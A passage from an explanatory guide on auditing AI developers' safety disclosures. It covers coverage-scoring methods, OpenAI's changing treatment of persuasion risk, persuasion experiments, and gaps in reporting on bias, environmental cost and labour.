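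The pathogen is the only event that both California and OpenAI would count. The Delphi scale covers all five events but rates election interference as minor unless it leads to something worse, such as voter suppression or the breakdown of democratic institutions.

OpenAI's framework removes further risks through its other criteria. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means that nobody could cause the same outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Its harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual job losses could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and still fail this last criterion. The measurability requirement is awkward because it excludes risks for which nobody has yet built a good test, though the research categories partly make up for this.

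OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms. This makes sense for a document that can stop a release, since a company that halted for every scam would soon ignore its own rules. But the framework shouldn't be read as a full list of what could go wrong, so it helps to record which floor or criterion removed each risk and check whether the company deals with that risk elsewhere.

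Floors are also partly set by negotiation. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later one gives the final figure of 50. Under the earlier text, the deaths in the hospital attack would not have met the threshold.

### A scale for scoring coverage

Once the list is ready, the reader can score how each document treats each risk. The five-level scale below is original to this reference, and the examples come from Tarn 2.

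- **0, absent.** The document never mentions the risk. Corvane's card has no word on political persuasion.
- **1, named.** The document mentions the risk and draws no conclusion. Corvane's framework lists hacking among the dangers it tracks.
- **2, asserted.** The document gives a conclusion and no test. Corvane writes that Tarn 2 "gives no meaningful help" with chemical weapons.
- **3, tested.** The document reports a method and a result. Tarn 2 answers 61% of a set of virology questions correctly.
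- **4, tested with threshold and reasoning.** The document also states in advance what result would have caused concern, and explains why. Corvane says that it would have delayed the release if Tarn 2 had broken into any of ten protected networks, explains how it chose them, and reports that the model got into none.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses a simpler scale, marking each subject as absent, mentioned or detailed. This works well for a quick survey of many models, but a long, specific description of a test could count as detailed even if the developer never explained what the result meant.

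The coder should keep the passage that justifies each score. Searching the whole text is safer than relying on headings, because section names vary widely. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them.

The coverage matrix shows the scores, with risks as rows and documents as columns. Two coders separately filled in this one for Tarn 2. Where they disagreed, the cell gives both scores, starting with the first coder's.

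| Risk | System card | Safety framework | Risk report | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hacking | 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Political persuasion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/1 |
| Overreliance by users | 1/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coders agree on 19 of the 24 cells, or 79%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, especially since so many cells are zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first coder gave 13 zeros, 5 ones, 3 twos, 2 threes and 1 four, and the second gave 13, 4, 3, 2 and 2. If each had scattered those scores over the table at random, they would have agreed on about 35% of cells:

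(13×13 + 5×4 + 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×2) / 24² = 204/576 ≈ 0.35

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.79 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.68 is substantial agreement, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 cells, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.93. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. All five disagreements here are one level apart, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is about 0.83.

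A reader mainly wants to know how good Corvane's best evidence is for each risk, which is the highest score in each row. The coders disagree about that score for four of the six risks. This is the most important problem with the scores, and neither figure shows it. The coders agree only on chemical weapons and hacking, where they score the risk report differently but the highest score doesn't change because the card already scores 4. Much of their agreement elsewhere is that a launch post or a framework contains nothing about the risk.

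The coders should therefore go through their disagreements one by one. In the hacking row, the risk report says that "internal testing found no concerning ability", and the coders differ over whether this describes a test. A rule that level 3 requires both a method and a result would make the score a 2. After agreeing on such rules, the coders should score a new document separately, because agreement reached by discussion doesn't show that the scale is clear.

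The matrix also needs to be scored for a particular product. Corvane ran its tests on the text-only developer interface. For the phone app that can read a user's email, scores of 3 or 4 should drop to 2 at most, unless Corvane explains why the results carry over.

### How published scorecards do it

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

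Reviewers can consider things a checklist would miss, such as a company whose public statements don't match its conduct. But outsiders can't measure how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The index also grades companies rather than releases, so Anthropic's C+ is weak evidence about any particular system card.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a more mechanical method. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. These scores aren't fully comparable, because Stanford changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. Stanford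 HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta fell from 60 to 31, much more than the average drop.

In a less formal comparison for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and their supporting documents, and condensed the most useful parts into trading cards. They found that developers often ran different tests, or ran the same test with different tools and settings, so two long documents could have few directly comparable results. The newsletter's comparison site now covers 28 models from nine developers. Its card for GPT-6 Astra prominently displays scores for reasoning and mathematics, which are easier to fit on a small card than evidence about safety.

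### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

One objection to scoring coverage is that it measures how much a company writes. A careful company with a small communications team would score badly, and a reckless one could raise its score by hiring someone to write about the missing risks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* provides some evidence for this. It found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index, and concluded that effort considerably influences scores. This is a limited problem for an index that claims only to measure transparency. It matters more for the *AI Safety Index*, where a company can get credit for answering the institute's own survey or endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which changes how any model behaves.

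The *AI Safety Index* also uses other kinds of evidence in its current harms domain: four sets of safety benchmarks, and indicators on matters such as user privacy and serious incidents. Companies with better grades for information sharing tend to have better grades for current harms, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the nine companies. This suggests that disclosure is related to conduct, but the same reviewers awarded both grades, and a good impression of a company in one domain may have influenced them in the other. Meta is an exception, with the fourth-best grade for information sharing but a D- for current harms, below two Chinese companies that disclose less.

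Two scorecards rated xAI very differently. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how complete each company's documentation was, and xAI scored about 80%, among the best. Seven months later, the *AI Safety Index* gave the company a failing grade. xAI's models and documents had changed by then, but the two scorecards also used different lists of risks. Among other things, the *Index*'s reviewers criticized the lack of any data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research. Future of Life Institute recommends that xAI test for this and tie its thresholds to release decisions. The scoring table in *AI Transparency Atlas* has rows for weapons, hacking, manipulation, child safety and privacy, but none for automating AI research, so xAI could not lose points for omitting it.

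A coverage matrix is open to the same objection, but not adding up the scores reduces the problem. A company can move a dozen cells from 0 to 1 in an afternoon by listing more risks, and a total would show this as progress. Reaching 3 requires a test, and reaching 4 exposes the company to criticism of its reasoning. Rows that never get above 2 should therefore stay on the list of gaps, however many documents mention the risk. The matrix also needs a separate note of what each test found, because a developer that reports a result with a threshold and full reasoning scores 4 whether the result is alarming or reassuring.

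## Persuasion and manipulation

A coverage matrix describes a developer's documents as they stood on one day, so it doesn't show whether the company never listed a missing risk or listed it and later dropped it. To find out, a reader can compare successive versions of the same document, then compare documents the company wrote for different audiences. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a good case to practise on. In less than two and a half years, the company listed persuasion as a severe risk, removed it, and listed much the same risk again under another name.

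### From tracked risk to usage policy and back

In its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models in several "Tracked Risk Categories" and to state the level of risk in each, before and after safeguards. The four main categories were cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy and persuasion. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) points out that persuasion had its own scale from low to critical and that OpenAI treated it as seriously as the other three. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. On paper, this meant that a model's persuasion rating alone could prevent its release.

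On February 7, 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated, and said it was working on a revised framework with refined thresholds and mitigation strategies. When the revision came out on April 15, persuasion was no longer a tracked category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, described "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to Maynard, OpenAI explained that risks like persuasion did not fit the criteria for a framework aimed at specified severe harms. OpenAI would instead use its usage policies to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations and investigate misuse after release.

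OpenAI also left persuasion out of its five research categories, so its promise to summarise its findings in those categories did not cover persuasion. From April 2025, omitting persuasion from a system card no longer broke any commitment in OpenAI's framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements. One of the four risks it covers is "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

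That entry doesn't contain the word "persuasion", so tracking a risk by its meaning is safer than tracking it by its name. It also helps to check whether the definition changed along with the name. The EU's definition also covers beliefs and the targeting of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's wording may be broad enough to include a chatbot that slowly misleads a finance minister, but all its examples are campaigns aimed at the public.

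A company's own list of changes is a poor substitute for comparing the old and new texts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the April 2025 revision, thezvi warned readers not to rely on the revision's appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete. If a risk has disappeared from the new text, the reader should write down where the company says it now deals with that risk, then look there for the definition, threshold, test and stated consequence that the old document contained.

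### The missing tiers

In the 2026 document, OpenAI defines risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation. The three risks with defined tiers each have a three-row table, and each row describes a level of ability and gives examples. At the top cyber tier, for instance, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The "Harmful manipulation" section, which comes between weapons and loss of control, has one short paragraph and no table. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially.

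The newness of the subject can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improving AI, but it still filled in all three rows.

OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but without the table, there are no tiers to review for manipulation. It also says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. A reader therefore can't tell what finding about manipulation, if any, would lead OpenAI to hold back a model.

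For comparison, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. A company following it would always assess all four of the Code's specified risks and define tiers for each, including at least one beyond what its models can currently do. METR says that the template may not fully comply with the Code and that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's particular tiers, so a company that departs from the template hasn't necessarily breached the Code. OpenAI's public document is also only a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, and the full version could contain more. But OpenAI describes itself as being in the early stages, so it is unlikely to have a finished set of tiers in private.

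The five-level coverage scale from the previous section would not capture any of this. Hacking and manipulation would both score 1 in this document, because OpenAI names them but reports no test results for either. A reader scoring a framework should add a column for whether each risk has a threshold.

OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update. So if it adds tiers for manipulation, there should be a dated record of the change.

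### Would monitoring work better than testing?

OpenAI argues that the best way to address many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, is through measures like monitoring after release rather than testing the model beforehand. This argument has considerable merit, because the damage from an influence operation depends on how many accounts the operator controls, who sees the messages and what else those people read. Developers can't observe these factors in a test before release.

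A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, also thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and more ambiguous than help with weapons or hacking. The same ability can do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. A company therefore can't simply treat all persuasiveness above a certain level as dangerous.

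However, OpenAI uses both testing and monitoring for its other risks. For example, it tests models for hacking ability before release and monitors their use afterwards. Testing for persuasion would also improve monitoring, since a company that knows how persuasive its model is can decide how closely to watch for influence campaigns.

Monitoring also has limits. A company can read what its model wrote for a customer, but it usually can't see whether anyone who received it changed their mind. And it can monitor only the models it controls. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that developers can combine filters, user monitoring and other safeguards when they control all access to a model, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, are hard to safeguard. He was discussing terrorism, but the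 problem is the same for propaganda. OpenAI's argument is therefore much weaker for a company that publishes its models' weights.

The main drawback of monitoring, for someone auditing a release, is that it produces nothing to read on launch day. Maynard accepts that OpenAI's internal responses to persuasion after April 2025 were real, but objects that they were discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses committed to in advance and no record of how they changed. A company can partly make up for this by reporting the misuse it finds, but such reports come after the event and describe only the operations the company caught.

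### Measuring persuasion

The claim that persuasion is too hard to test has become less convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research. The team registered the design of each experiment before collecting data.

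In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

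| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, had good conditions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after the coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

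The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was.

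Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This weakens monitoring that depends on complaints, because people who don't notice a false claim won't report it.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

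Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. So the study strengthens the case that developers can measure persuasion, but gives less support to the idea that a single conversation is dangerous. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

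The experiments also measured persuasion, which is broader than harmful manipulation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about ordinary policy questions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that outside a paid survey it is hard to get people to sit through such a long conversation, and that a campaign's reach can matter more than how persuasive each message is. As OpenAI could fairly point out, the experiments don't measure the harm from a real influence operation. Developers' tests for weapons risks don't measure the harm from a real attack either. They check whether the model has an ability that an attacker would need, and the same approach works for persuasion.

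The full study would be too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, but a smaller version would be practical. Judging from the paper's margins of error, about 250 conversations with a new model and 250 in a control group would measure the model's effect to within roughly 4 points. That is enough to detect an effect of 13 or 14 points, but not to rank two similar models. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, the participants' conversation time would cost around £1,400.

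A developer could attach a threshold to such a test. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a proposal to require stronger safeguards for a model that could dramatically increase the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion. Corvane, for example, could say that Tarn 2 reaches the middle tier if it shifts attitudes as much as trained canvassers do at a tenth of the cost. Current models may already have reached that level, so Corvane would also need a higher tier, perhaps an effect of 5 points that lasts for three months. These numbers are invented, but readers could dispute them, which they can't do with OpenAI's framework because it gives none.

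### Maynard's four filters

Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks companies tend to include in the frameworks they write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks left out "orphan risks".

Persuasion has trouble with all four, in different ways:

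- *Measurability* is the filter that the new experiments weaken most. A developer can now copy a published method.
- *Severity* probably did the most to exclude persuasion in 2025, since a manipulated election usually falls below OpenAI's severity floor. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a related criticism to Goldman and Kahn. She said that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and in authoritarian states.
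- *Auditability* is a problem because outsiders can rarely trace a change in public opinion to a particular model, or check how well a company enforces its usage policies.
- *Competitive cost* is high because the things that make a model persuasive also make it useful. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's advantage by making it write 51 words every 92 seconds, and no company could sell a chatbot like that.

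Maynard also introduces the "safety differential", the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. A reader can find OpenAI's by comparing the two frameworks.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Named, with reasons for limited study |
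| Hacking | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Included in loss of control |
| Escaping human control | Several research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Neither tracked nor a research category | Named, no tiers |

Manipulation is the only risk in the table that the company's own framework does not cover at all. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger suddenly grew between the two documents, and concludes that regulators in California and the EU had begun to influence the list. Most of that influence probably came from the EU, because its Code specifies harmful manipulation and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

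The differential is an imperfect measure of what a company neglects, because politics also shapes regulators' lists. Goldman and Kahn reported that, while the Code was being drafted, some members of the European Parliament voiced concern that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. If the EU had left manipulation out of the final text, OpenAI's differential would have been much smaller, even though its models and framework would have been the same.

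Maynard's paper is a preprint. He drafted it with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he analyses. He then spent three days rewriting the draft himself. The documents he compares are public, so readers can check his conclusions against them.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI is not unusual in this respect. Maynard found that companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires disclosure, but most of their voluntary frameworks omit it. In October 2026, Casper told the Harvard Gazette that AI companies' evaluations and reporting focused mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

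Google DeepMind is an exception. In September 2025 it added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. So a company can include this risk in a voluntary framework.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said that the ability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. This is more informative than silence because readers can check whether the reason still holds, now that understanding has improved. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so anyone auditing a recent Claude model should check whether the current policy still gives this reason. Meta's February 2025 framework concentrated on cybersecurity and on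 chemical and biological weapons. Leaving out persuasion is more serious for the models whose weights Meta publishes, because Meta can't monitor how people use the copies they download.

### What the comparison can't prove about motive

The documents show what OpenAI changed and when, but they are weak evidence of why. OpenAI may have sincerely concluded that persuasion was less severe than the risks it kept, struggled to build a good test, or wanted to avoid a rule that could soon block a profitable model. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered in comments to Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested more cautiously that the company might now see persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

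OpenAI's stated criteria don't settle whether it was right to remove persuasion from its framework, because it published the new definition of severe harm in the same revision. A critic can say that OpenAI wrote the definition to exclude persuasion, while a defender can say that it first decided what the framework was for and then applied that decision consistently.

Earlier system cards could provide better evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models seemed to be "inching up" on them. To check whether this happened at OpenAI, a reader can collect the persuasion ratings it published under the old framework. Bogen's worry has more force if those ratings were rising towards "high" before April 2025 than if they were low and steady. Even a clear rise would not establish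 OpenAI's motive, so it is more useful to ask the company what persuasion result would now make it delay a release.

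## Effects on society

Severity floors exclude many harms besides persuasion, including some that are small each time they happen and become serious only because they happen so often. Suppose employers screen job applications with Corvane's Tarn 2, and it rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group two percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants from other groups. No applicant could notice this. But if employers use it on a million applications from qualified members of that group in a year, there would be 20,000 extra rejections. Nobody could easily say how much of this was due to Corvane and how much to the employers.

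Safety frameworks mostly ignore effects on privacy, the environment and work, as well as harm to people who come to depend on a chatbot. An auditor has to look for these in the developer's other disclosures and in measurements by outsiders.

### From missing tests to missing reports

A few years ago, developers could fairly say that many of these effects had no good tests. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. Most covered only text, several kinds of risk had very few tests, and most tests examined a model's output in isolation. In a post about an earlier version of the review, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of evaluations tested what a model could do, 9.1% studied people interacting with it, and 5.3% studied its wider effects.

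Since then, outsiders have published many tests for bias and harmful content, and the persuasion experiments show that researchers can study thousands of people talking to a model. Testing in realistic conditions has improved less. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, still called the available methods insufficient for understanding how these systems perform in real use. For bias and harmful content, though, the main problem now is that developers report too little.

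### What developers report at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; updated version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources and developers wrote 17. In the other 20, developers reported results for both their own models and other companies'. The search ended in October 2025, so it missed the 2026 releases.

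They scored each report in seven categories, adapted from *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** nothing, or only generic remarks;
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "We check for X";
- **2:** concrete results, with little about the method;
- **3:** enough detail about the method for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

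A report could score 1 on environmental and financial costs just by giving technical details, such as chip type and training time, from which someone could estimate those costs. No level of the scale requires a report to say in advance what result would have caused concern, so a report could score 3 and still leave readers unsure whether the result was good. Two annotators independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

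Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because each release report received a score in all seven categories, including zeros, while an outside paper about bias was scored only under bias. The 0.77 also appears to include developers' later reports, since the study's quarterly figures for release reports alone average about 0.56. Without the zeros, the average for release reports rises to about 1.7. Developers therefore tend to give less detail than outsiders on the subjects they address, but the bigger problem is that they usually don't address a subject.

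| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outside sources often tested several models, so there are far more results than sources. In the first six categories, developers' reports were still much less detailed than outside ones after Reuel and colleagues controlled for the provider, its country, the year and whether the model's weights were public. There were no outside results on labour to compare.

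Companies' scores also differed widely. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its releases. Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests behind these scores.

A developer that disclosed it had not tested for something would still have scored 0, but the annotators found no such disclosure.

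### The decline in reporting

Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on environmental costs and bias had declined. Weighting their quarterly averages by the number of releases gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Releases | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

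The fall in environmental reporting is large. The trend in bias reporting is less certain, because the score rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 releases, so a few careful reports could have caused the rise.

Averages can also fall because new companies that report little enter the market, so it helps to follow one company over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

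In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in environmental reporting using a different set of models. They examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with no environmental data and too little technical information to estimate it.

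Some companies have stopped publishing figures they used to disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. An auditor should look for such reversals, because a company that has already published a figure can't easily say that it is impossible to measure.

### The reasons developers gave

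Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why reporting was so thin. Five worked at companies, and the others came from non-profits, universities and a civil society organisation. None of them is named.

Some of the reasons were commercial or political. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies that didn't want to look bad "just don't report anything". Harmful content gets more attention, partly because companies worry about embarrassing outputs and partly because it is easier to define and measure.

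Other reasons were practical. Interviewees said that designing new tests takes a lot of time and that some organisations lack the staff. One academic said there were no evaluations for bias because bias depends so much on context. That is too strong, given the 465 outside results, but a general bias test may reveal little about a particular use. Emissions are hard to calculate when a developer rents its computers, because they depend on the local electricity supply and some providers won't disclose where their data centres are.

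A sample of ten people recruited through the researchers' contacts can't show how common each reason is. But the decline in environmental reporting supports the commercial explanation, because developers managed to report these figures in 2022. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and labour more to a lack of reliable methods. This seems right for some parts of privacy but less convincing for labour, because a company doesn't need new methods to report how many people labelled its data, which countries they worked in and what they were paid.

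### What only the developer can disclose

For each missing subject, an auditor should ask whether anyone else could supply the information.

| Effect | What outsiders can measure | What only the developer can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and harmful content | How the model's answers differ between groups, and what abuse it will produce | Its full training data, and problems it found and fixed before release |
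| Privacy | Whether an attacker can make the model repeat personal data | Whose data it trained on, how long it keeps conversations and who can read them |
| Environmental cost | Energy use of models with public weights | Energy and water use, and the location of data centres, for a closed model |
| Labour behind the model | Conditions of workers willing to talk | Total numbers, countries, pay and psychological support |
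| Effects on work | Jobs and wages across an economy | Which tasks and occupations customers use the model for |
| Dependence on a chatbot | How the model treats a simulated vulnerable user | How many real users show signs of dependence, and whether an update changed that |

An omission should count for more if an auditor can't recover the missing information. If Corvane publishes no bias test, an auditor can send Tarn 2 a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers. This takes time and money, and people who adopt the model on launch day have to decide without the result. But if Corvane doesn't disclose how much energy it used for training, the auditor can't find out by doing more work.

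Anthropic's entries in the Reuel study illustrate the difference. All nine of its release reports scored zero on environmental costs, such as energy use, and the study found no outside results on those costs either. It did find 29 outside results about bias in Anthropic's models and 101 about sensitive content, so a reader could learn a good deal about how Claude behaved from other people's work.

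Outsiders can sometimes estimate what a developer has not disclosed. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested a method for estimating training emissions on models from Hugging Face. For about 74% of the models with disclosed figures, the estimate was within a factor of two. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the estimate was 1,010 tonnes and Meta's figure was 1,900. A factor of two is enough to tell a small footprint from a huge one. But the method could be checked only against models whose developers had disclosed figures, and companies that keep their models closed usually publish less of the information that an estimate needs.

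Readers also can't reliably estimate a model's energy use from another model's, because the amounts vary so widely. Luccioni and colleagues report that answering 1,000 queries took between 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny language model and 3,426 watt-hours for a large one.

When developers publish nothing, poor estimates can spread. In 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Someone then combined this remark with a figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post, and got 3 watt-hours for a chatbot query. Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old. Even so, Luccioni and colleagues found that 53 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with search. Such errors can also hurt developers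 if the true figure is lower.

### Reading the environmental figures that exist

Some large companies publish useful numbers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that Meta gives training emissions for each Llama release, and that Google gives energy and emissions per prompt for its Gemini apps but leaves out training. Readers therefore can't compare the two companies' figures directly.

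Training figures alone can badly understate a model's energy use. Suppose, using invented figures, that Tarn 2 uses 1 watt-hour per answer and gives 200 million answers a day. Its answers would use 200 megawatt-hours a day, and after 18 days they would have used more than the 3,500 megawatt-hours that Luccioni and colleagues list for training Llama 4 Scout. An auditor should therefore record whether a company's number covers training, use or both.

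Reported emissions also depend on the accounting method. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.3 based on the electricity grids where it trained the model, but effectively zero after counting its purchases of renewable electricity. Both numbers can be correct, but a company that publishes only the second leaves out information readers need to understand the physical footprint. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the same 11,390 tonnes to the whole Llama 3 family, so it is also worth checking which models a figure covers.

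### Work and dependence

The Reuel study is little help with effects on jobs or dependence on chatbots. It covered only what developers can assess before deployment, and its labour category concerns the people who label data and moderate content.

To assess effects on work, an auditor should look for information about how the model is used. National statistics might show that companies are hiring fewer junior accountants, but they can't show how much Tarn 2 contributed. Corvane could narrow this down by saying what share of Tarn 2's use comes from businesses and which tasks they give the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers business and consumer use, the largest external products and the number of users, and found that usage and economic impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

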